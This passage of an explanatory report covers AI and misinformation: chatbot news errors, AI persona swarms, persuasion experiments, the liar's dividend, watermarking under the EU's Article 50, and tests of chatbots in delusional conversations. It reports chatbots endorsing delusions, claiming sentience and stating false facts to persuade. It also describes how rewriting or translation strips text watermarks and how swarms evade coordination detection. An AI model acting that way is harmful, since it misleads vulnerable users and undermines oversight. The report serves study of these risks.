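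These counts of posts and views measure how much false material there was, but not whether it changed what anyone did. There is better evidence that the two smaller hoaxes affected behaviour, because investigators can compare when a picture appeared with when a share index fell or a train stopped.

### When the chatbot gets the news wrong

Chatbots can also misreport events by accident. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants common questions about the news, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. According to DW, journalists then graded about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

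The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to the Greek news site Reporter. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31% of answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies or outdated information. For example, Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it did not account for the May 2025 vote.

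Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so much of the 45% headline figure came from one product. The 45% also counts true statements with bad links as problems, so it doesn't measure how many answers would misinform a reader. The 20% figure is closer to that share.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for audiences. Blind grading prevents journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but they could still grade all of them too harshly. The tests also used products from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

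An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of the answers. The EBU sees improvement since then but warns against comparing the two studies directly, because the first involved only one publisher. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, describes a later Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, with similar results. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

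Breaking news is harder still, because the right answer may be that nobody knows yet. In the EBU's study, the assistants hardly ever declined to answer. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims from June 2025, a month that included a war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two American lawmakers. The chatbots repeated the false claims about 28% of the time. NewsGuard picks claims it already knows are false, so the rate for everyday questions should be lower.

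The following month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast led to tsunami warnings around the ocean. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) compares what Grok wrote with the official record for Hawaii. The authorities issued their warning at 2.43 p.m. and kept it in force until after 10.30 p.m. Before the waves had arrived, Grok told people that the authorities had cancelled the warning at 3.23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe.

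Four minutes after making this claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Not every user got the wrong answer, then, and two neighbours comparing their phones might have discovered the error. But a person who asked once and got the wrong answer had no reason to ask again. People also reported that the AI summaries above Google's search results gave false information about the warnings. Google replied that its search results update quickly and now showed a dedicated alert. Luckily, the tsunami did no major damage, so the mistake had no known victims.

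Grok also gave inconsistent and often wrong verdicts on AI-made war footage during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, according to an analysis of about 130,000 of its posts by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) cites this analysis.

How much this matters depends on how many people get news this way. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called them their main source. In Britain, 21% of adults told the regulator Ofcom that they had used AI for news in the past month, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. Most of these people have other sources that could correct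 a mistake, but few regularly check the chatbot's sources. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 4% said they often or always clicked through to them, compared with 19% for search engines.

### Coordinated AI accounts

Fake pictures and chatbot errors mislead people about events, but AI can also mislead them about what other people think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas that pass for unconnected members of the public. They call such a group a swarm. Its accounts would keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, respond to events as they happen, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

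Much of the danger comes from how people use other people's opinions. Suppose each person's opinion on a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, like the data points in Chandra and colleagues' model. If ten people reach the same view independently, a reader who began undecided should become about 98% sure of it. If one operator is behind all ten accounts, together they provide as much evidence as one opinion at most, and none if the operator doesn't care what is true. A reader who cannot tell the difference becomes very confident for no good reason, even though each account seemed only mildly persuasive.

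A swarm of AI-run accounts could mislead people without posting an outright lie, by making a rare opinion look common. It could also flood a critic with abuse that seems to come from the public. Varied AI-written messages would make older detection methods less effective, because those methods look for accounts that behave too much alike.

Schroeder and colleagues try to separate what has happened from what they predict. Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) and invented news outlets appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Research they cite found that AI tools can help propagandists publish more without losing credibility. They also point to the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read. Its apparent purpose is to get its claims into the text language models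 learn from, so that chatbots repeat them.

These examples show that people already use AI in influence operations, but none is a swarm in the article's full sense, because none combines persistent, adaptive personas with little human supervision. Nor do they show that such operations change opinions. In the article's best-measured example, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter by hand in 2016, and researchers detected no effect on users' opinions or on whether they voted. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that it had to rely on human labour, which AI would largely replace.

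Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms search continuously for patterns of coordination that would be very unlikely among independent users, and that outsiders audit the results. One advantage is that nobody has to judge whether a post is true. But genuine campaigners also post the same message at the same time, and wrongly accusing them of being bots would silence people the system should protect. They acknowledge this difficulty and expect operators to imitate grassroots campaigns more closely as detection improves.

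### Why more persuasive models were less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion with 76,977 British adults. Most participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

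The researchers instructed the models to argue in different ways, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Instructing them to supply many facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply asking them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against the fear that swarms will succeed by tailoring messages to each audience, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested private conversations, not posts from a crowd.

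The researchers then used an AI model with web search to grade 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after checking a sample of its grades against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

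Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a reward model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Accuracy could fall even if the reward model only favoured replies with more claims, because a chatbot that must produce 25 claims in a short conversation may run out of facts it can state reliably.

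If that explanation is right, the errors are a by-product of persuasion, not the reason it works. The evidence favours this view. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the researchers detected no extra effect from false claims after accounting for the total number of claims. A developer might therefore be able to remove the errors and keep most of the persuasive effect, but has little reason to do so if the only aim is to persuade.

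Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points. It produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

The participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics. If one adult in 100 chose to have such a conversation with a chatbot, and each moved by the average 9.4 points, opinion across the country would shift by less than 0.1 points. After a month, the shift would be about 0.04 points. Rival campaigns with their own chatbots would also partly cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments outside a survey.

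### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think that this shortage of willing listeners limits the effect of every kind of false content. They argue that false stories were easy to produce before AI, and that people already had more of them than they could read. In their view, the effect depends on how many people want such stories, and using AI to produce more does not give anyone more time to read them.

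In the Russian influence operation of 2016, 1% of Twitter's users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the operation's content. On average, they saw about 230 times as much of it as other users did. If people like these follow such accounts because they already agree with them, more posts will mostly reach the same readers.

Some recent deepfakes have also had small audiences. In August 2026, NewsGuard found fake videos on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Even if every view had come from a different person in Ukraine, that would be less than half a percent of the population, and subscribers to such channels are not representative of it.

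Fakes drew hundreds of millions of views during the Iran war, but that may be a small share of what people saw. If 500 million people each scrolled past 100 posts a day, they would see 700 billion posts in two weeks, and 500 million views of fakes would be about 0.07% of them. A view may also mean only that a video passed across someone's screen.

People who spread false pictures of the Iran war did not need AI. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, found that much of the false imagery was old footage with a new caption. According to PolitiFact, a video posted in March as the bombing of Tel Aviv showed a chemical warehouse exploding in Tianjin, China, in 2015. If old footage was enough to deceive people, AI-made footage of an explosion may only have replaced it, and about as many people could have been deceived without AI.

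Many fakes that spread probably have little effect. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 items of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which people had seen tens of millions of times. It judged that 58.9% had little or no potential for specific consequences. The other 41.1% could cause or contribute to harm, ranging from financial loss to serious unrest. Full Fact chose these items as examples, so the percentages don't describe AI-made misinformation in general, and potential for harm is not evidence that harm occurred.

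The sceptics' case is strongest for ordinary politics, where most people have made up their minds and can ignore what bores them. It is weaker in an emergency, because almost everyone wants news, including people who would never seek out propaganda. The size of the audience also matters less. The Lancaster photograph could have stopped the trains even if only Network Rail's controllers had seen it.

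The argument about demand doesn't cover chatbot errors either. The people in Hawaii who asked whether the tsunami warning was still in force wanted accurate information, but Grok gave some of them a false answer. The number of people who act on a chatbot's reply before hearing from anyone else limits this kind of harm.

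## Do fakes make people doubt what is true, and do labels help?

A fake can mislead people who believe it, and it can also make people doubt things that are true. Suppose a faked video shows a mayor taking a bribe. One resident believes it. Another is unsure whether it is real, but holds no false belief about it. A third decides that all local news is unreliable and ignores an accurate warning about the water supply. His general distrust may do more harm than the first resident's false belief, but researchers who asked only whether people believed the video would count him as not fooled.

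In an early study of synthetic political video, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) examined deception, uncertainty and trust in news as separate outcomes. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, take that work to mean that a fake may lower trust in the news indirectly, by first making people uncertain.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. They described two ways to get it. An accused person could produce a doctored recording that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky because an expert may expose it. Or he could simply call the genuine recording a fake. Chesney and Citron expected the dividend from such denials to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public"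 about deepfakes.

The tactic doesn't require AI. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", one of several cases in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and a claim that it was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

If guilty and innocent politicians are equally likely to deny a damaging video, a careful viewer should learn little from a denial. Her confidence should depend more on how many damaging videos are fake. Even after a denial, she can be 99% sure that a given video is real if one in 100 is fake, but only 80% sure if one in five is. A guilty politician therefore benefits when strangers make fakes of other people, because viewers become less sure that a real video of him is real. An innocent politician also benefits, because viewers of a fake about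 him are less sure of his guilt.

### Do false claims of fakery work?

Schiff and colleagues tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a video of it, and others read text based on the transcript. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. They then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

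When people had read about the scandal, false claims that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and those that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Some of this difference may come from people who moved only to neutral. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile to the politician.

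The claims mostly failed when people had watched the video. Only one of four comparisons showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues think that people believe video is harder to fake than text, and so find the excuse less believable. They also point to the wording, since the politician only had to deny a story in the text version but had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake in the video version.

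One experiment compared politicians' replies to a scandal reported in text. Falsely calling the story fake won slightly more support than apologising (0.10 standard deviations), but its lead over a plain denial was smaller (0.06) and not statistically significant. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore be the same benefit politicians got from denying things long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues also raise the possibility that plain denials work better now because people know how much false material is around. Their experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

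The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response. That is some reassurance, but each participant saw only one or two such claims, and people who hear the same excuse every week for years might react differently. Trust also had limited room to fall, because only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no such claims said they trusted the media.

### Has better synthetic video changed the result?

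The one success against video came in the later of the two video experiments, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the earlier one. This would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction. But the later experiment also recruited participants through a different company and took place just after an American election, when people may have been readier to blame the other party.

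In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or claimed the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they claimed the video was a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

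This is a far larger effect than Schiff and colleagues found. But nobody in the German experiment saw a politician stay silent, and an apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so the gap of more than a point could come largely from the damage done by the apology. The German participants also didn't know the politicians, whereas half the clips in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers, which may have made those clips harder to explain away.

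The false claim did make people more likely to think the video was fake, but that accounted for only about a sixth of the benefit to the politician's leadership scores. Even people who read an apology, which in effect confirmed that the video was real, were unsure about one of the clips. Their average rating for it was 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant manipulated. However, the researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them suspicious.

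As in the American experiments, the claim had no detectable effect on trust in the media. People who thought the clip was fake trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but this may be because people who already distrust the media are quicker to suspect a video is fake.

A politician who falsely claims that evidence is fake can keep more support than one who apologises, even when the evidence is a video, but it is not clear that video has lost its power as evidence since 2021. Researchers could check this by repeating the first American experiment with the same clips and the same comparison with politicians who stay silent. Nobody has tested whether the excuse still works when a politician uses it repeatedly.

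### How well people recognise AI-made video

People may be right to hesitate, because they are now poor at telling good synthetic video from real footage. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 genuine clips and 18 AI-made ones, and asked which were which. Participants correctly identified 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still image, but only 49% of those in which it had extended footage beyond the original frame (outpainting) and 43% of those made entirely from a written description.

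They also mistook 36% of the genuine clips for AI, so they were only slightly more likely to call a clip AI-made when it was generated from a written description than when it was real. Suppose that 5% of the videos in someone's feed were generated this way and the rest were genuine. If she judged them as these participants did, only about 6% of the videos she thought were AI-made would actually be AI-made, barely more than the 5% in her feed as a whole.

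Each technique had only six AI clips, so one or two unusually good fakes could have changed the scores considerably. The clips also came from three video generators, so some of the gap between techniques may reflect the quality of the generator.

People may not know how bad they are at telling AI-generated videos from real ones. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of videos on health, the environment and entertainment, each matching a video made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney to real footage of the same subject. Overconfidence in telling the two apart was associated with people's intentions to share videos. This is a correlation, so making people less confident might not change what they share.

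*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched real and AI-made videos of scenes without faces. Their gaze differed between videos they thought were real and videos they thought were fake, but not between the real videos and the AI-made ones.

### When a warning makes people less accurate

A general warning that fakes are common may make people doubt genuine videos too, because it doesn't tell them which videos are fake.

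Suppose someone sees 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake. Before a warning, she recognises 40% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine videos. Afterwards, she is more suspicious and recognises 60% of the fakes, but she also rejects 20% of the genuine videos.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes recognised (of 50) | 20 | 30 |
| Genuine videos accepted (of 950) | 855 | 760 |
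| Correct judgements (of 1,000) | 875 | 790 |

She catches ten more fakes but wrongly rejects 95 more genuine videos, so her overall accuracy falls from 87.5% to 79%. In this example, the warning improves accuracy only if more than a third of the videos are fake.

Many detection experiments, including the one by Sarfraz and colleagues, use equal numbers of real and fake items. With that mix, the same warning would raise her accuracy from 65% to 70%, so researchers could report success for a warning that made people less accurate at home. A warning that lowers accuracy may still be useful, though, because it may be worth doubting several genuine messages to catch one fake that could cost a family its savings.

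The numbers in the example are invented, but there is evidence that the side effect is real. Grohmann and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 which found that awareness of misinformation can turn into general distrust and make accurate information less believable. One of these studies, by Toni van der Meer and colleagues, examined how warnings can lower the credibility of news in general. Schiff and colleagues cite Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow for the related concern that deepfakes lead people to distrust all content, authentic or not.

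### How marks work and where they are lost

A label on a particular video could avoid this problem by giving people a reason to doubt that video and not the others. Whoever adds the label must first know that AI made the video, and the most direct way to make this known is for the AI system to mark what it makes. A Hungarian news report, Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), describes the main methods.

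A provenance record is data attached to a file about where the file came from and how it was changed. The most common standard, C2PA, protects the record cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. But the record is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and a website may remove it when someone uploads the file.

A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID, for example, makes tiny changes to an image's pixels or a recording's sound frequencies that people can't notice but software can detect. According to Infostart, such marks survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. A determined person may still be able to remove one.

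Text has no pixels, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. A chatbot often has several suitable words to choose from, and a secret key makes it slightly more likely to pick some of them. Short texts are hard to mark reliably this way, because ordinary text can match the pattern by chance. Suppose the key puts half of all possible words on a favoured list. Ordinary text would use favoured words about 50% of the time, and watermarked text perhaps 60%. In 50 words, watermarked text would have about 30 favoured words instead of 25, but ordinary text would reach 30 by chance about 10% of the time. In 200 words, watermarked text would have about 120 instead of 100, which ordinary text would reach by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

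Rewriting weakens the pattern. If someone replaced half of those 200 words without knowing the key, the share of favoured words would fall to about 55%, and about 1 in 11 ordinary texts would score that high. Translating the text into another language and back, or rephrasing it with a model that doesn't add the mark, can remove the mark almost completely.

Each labelling method fails in different circumstances, so a draft of the EU's code of practice recommended using several together, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency*. For example, a watermark in the pixels may survive a screenshot that removes the provenance record.

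### What an absent label shows

A video without a label may still be fake. Its maker may have used an AI system that adds no marks, or may have removed the marks it added. The video may also be old footage with a false caption, like much of the false imagery of the Iran war, which never had an AI mark.

A missing label can even mislead people who take it as a sign that a video is genuine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 videos are AI-made, and ten of those are meant to deceive. If only the makers of the other 90 label their videos, 910 videos have no label, including the ten deceptive ones. The chance that an unlabelled video is a deliberate fake is then 1.1%, up from 1% for any video before labelling.

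An AI label doesn't show that a video is false, either. Someone may have used AI to animate a map in an accurate documentary, or to restore a genuine but damaged recording. A provenance record also can't show that a scene wasn't staged.

Records on genuine footage could reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a video with an intact record from the camera that filmed it. Even without such a record, a well-known original is sometimes enough to expose a fake. In 2018, a doctored picture showed Emma González, a survivor of a school shooting in Florida, tearing up the American Constitution. Fact-checkers could quickly expose it because the real photograph, in which she tore up a shooting target, was already circulating widely, but many people still believed the fake.

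Chesney and Citron warned that systems for authenticating content would be of limited use until the main platforms adopted one and perhaps required it. Until then, most witnesses will have footage without an authentication record, and a liar may cite the missing record as proof that the footage is fake. Chesney and Citron also feared that public figures would start recording their whole lives to have an alibi against fakes, which would greatly reduce everyone's privacy.

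### What labels do to viewers

Labels are already common. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos as AI-made (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it detects a standard mark or when users disclose AI use. TikTok's figure doesn't show how many viewers notice a label or whether it changes what they believe. Google has warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

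A label may not undo the harm even if viewers notice and believe it. PsyPost describes an experiment in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake. Seeing a fake twice made the damage worse among American participants, though it did not make the false claims more believable. Most of the effects had faded by the end of the week, but a fake that appears just before an election could still affect the vote.

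Wrong labels are a further risk. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, point out that labels such as "misinformation" have been used to attack news organisations and political opponents. In the German experiment, a politician's false claim raised suspicion of a genuine video by about a point on a seven-point scale, which suggests why such attacks could work. People might believe a platform's mistaken label even more readily, because the platform has less obvious reason to lie. Detection software has made such mistakes, including with the genuine video of Israel's prime minister in a café.

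A trial of labels should therefore measure how they affect belief in unlabelled videos, both genuine and fake, as well as in labelled ones. It should also use a realistic share of fakes, for the same reason as a trial of warnings.

### What Article 50 requires

The EU now requires both hidden marks and visible labels. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page divides these duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally.

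Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can read the mark and others can detect the content as AI-made. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and able to work across different systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". This duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or leave the original largely unchanged. Providers must also ensure that a chatbot's users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

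Under the EU's AI Act, deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. The definition in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. The label must be clear to an ordinary viewer without special software, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. For obvious satire or fiction, a less intrusive notice is enough. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

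All of these duties are in force as of December 2026. They began to apply on 2 August, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). Content from before August needs no label. National authorities do most of the enforcing. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two.

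A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives companies an approved way to comply with Article 50, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) from watermarking, although Article 50 has no exception for short texts. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code also encourages platforms to preserve provenance records. The firm expects difficult questions about who is liable when someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it.

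The visible-label rule doesn't cover many of the people who make fakes. The AI Act does not apply to personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes a picture of a collapsed bridge as a prank and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, though someone who regularly earns money from such posts does. The system that made the prank picture should still have put a hidden mark in it. If a railway's controllers could check for that mark in seconds, finding it would give them a strong reason to doubt the picture, but if they found none, they would still have to send someone to look at the bridge.

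## Which changes to chatbots reduce the harm?

Labels identifying text as AI-generated do little to help someone in a private conversation with a chatbot, who already knows that a machine is writing. Developers have instead tried to change what the chatbot writes, or to switch to a different model or involve another person when a conversation looks dangerous. In tests on difficult conversations, some newer models encourage delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. There is much less evidence on whether people who use these newer models are better off.

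### How each safeguard is meant to work

The most basic safeguard is to train the model to write better replies. If this works, no separate system has to detect that something is wrong. For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated replies from different models.

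Most other safeguards depend on detection, in which software searches a conversation for signs of danger and triggers a response if it finds any. One response is routing, which OpenAI uses to move sensitive conversations from one model to a safer one. The safer model still reads the earlier messages, so it has to change the course of a conversation that the first model helped to write.

Reminders to take a break during long sessions might interrupt someone like Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for more than 14 hours a day. But users can ignore them, and many harmful conversations may be too short to trigger one. In chat logs from people harmed by chatbots, half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer.

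Other safeguards involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact, who must accept within a week. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to take less than an hour. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact is told in a short message that self-harm came up, but isn't shown any of the chat.

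Only talk of self-harm triggers this alert, so a delusion alone would not set it off. The user must also have set up the alert beforehand and can remove the contact at any time. Someone who comes to suspect his family may well do so.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts about acute distress. Age checks are meant to give minors such protections even if they claim to be older. The checks either ask for proof of age or estimate it from how the person uses the chatbot. Age checks would not have helped Brooks, who was 47, or Ms A, the 26-year-old medical professional in California.

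Memory limits either stop a chatbot from carrying facts about a user into later conversations or reduce how much of a long conversation it reads. Starting a new conversation without saved memory removes the chatbot's earlier statements agreeing with the user from its context, although the user still remembers them.

### From 27% to 92%

OpenAI tested its October 2025 update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Software scored whether the replies complied with the company's guides to good behaviour. In conversations involving severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the updated model. OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and estimated how often bad replies occurred in real use.

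| | Automated score, August to October | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Fewer non-compliant replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 97% | 42% | about 80% |

In the first row, the automated score implies that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians saw a much smaller drop of 39%. Both figures can be right because the clinicians used GPT-4o as the baseline and read a different set of replies.

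The automated test measured how closely replies followed guides that OpenAI had also used to teach the model. A high score therefore shows that the model learned to follow the guides, but not that the guides were right. Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

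OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the 8% rate of bad replies does not apply to ordinary users' conversations.

Even a reply that every clinician approved of might not help the user, who could ignore it, take his question to another chatbot or stop confiding in anyone. Ms A relapsed while using GPT-5, largely without its encouragement. To measure outcomes, researchers would have to find out what happened to people afterwards, for example whether they became less sure of a delusion or stayed out of hospital.

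### Replaying real conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test by outside researchers, used 589 excerpts from the chatbot conversations of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Most excerpts were about 20 messages long. They came from the same collection of logs that the team had used in an earlier study of delusional spirals.

For each message from the user, the model under test read the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next message in the original conversation.

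The researchers grouped four behaviours as delusion-linked: endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the chatbot does not have, and mystical talk. The last column of the table covers only stretches of conversation chosen for the self-harm test, in which the user had already expressed suicidal thoughts.

| | Delusion-linked behaviour, average of four | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
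|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4's 15.6% comes mostly from mystical talk, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the relevant stretches. It hardly ever endorsed a delusion, but it claimed or implied sentience in 13.9%. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 replied, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset." A smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, answered the same message that it had no feelings in the human sense.

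Newer models sometimes did worse. GPT-4 Turbo had a delusion-linked rate of 32.3%, well below that of its successor, GPT-4o. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before it replied lowered its rate by 2.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In one case, a large Qwen model's reasoning failed to prevent a harmful reply. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but then treated the conversation as a role-play and declared its love for a user who wanted to travel the world telling people about it.

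Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had one of the lowest delusion-linked rates but almost never discouraged self-harm. A test that counted only harmful statements would rank it among the safest, even though it gave very little help to people thinking of suicide.

The researchers deliberately picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so nearly any new set of replies would look better. The original replies, at least 64% of them written by GPT-4o, had a delusion-linked rate of 86.2%. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. Part of that drop may also come from memory and hidden instructions that the replay left out. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's new replies, a gap of 34.7 points with an uncertainty range of 27.7 to 41.6.

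The judge, GPT-5.1, also made mistakes. On messages that people had already labelled, it agreed with the majority 79.8% of the time. Its score after correcting for chance agreement was 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Human judges are imperfect too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested ChatGPT with simulated users, found that each human grader agreed more with a model judge than with the other human. Errors like these make differences of a few points unreliable, but they could produce a gap of 35 points only if they heavily favoured GPT-5.4.

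A model in the replay also gets no benefit from its own good replies. If GPT-5.4 corrects a user at the first message, the second message it sees still follows GPT-4o's original encouragement. The test is therefore a better guide to routing, in which a safer model takes over a conversation that another model has already mishandled, than to how GPT-5.4 would handle a conversation from the start, for which it is a poor guide.

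### Does a longer conversation make the chatbot less safe?

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. With 350 additional messages, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Across their measures, each extra 100 messages raised delusion-linked behaviour and lowered discouragement of self-harm or violence, both by about four points.

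These failures vary in seriousness, and a reply could count as one even if the user's latest message was about something else. The self-harm stretches came from only six people. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could be used for the longer version, so the 41.1% comes partly from different conversations than the 30.0%. Some of the rise may therefore reflect which people had such long conversations.

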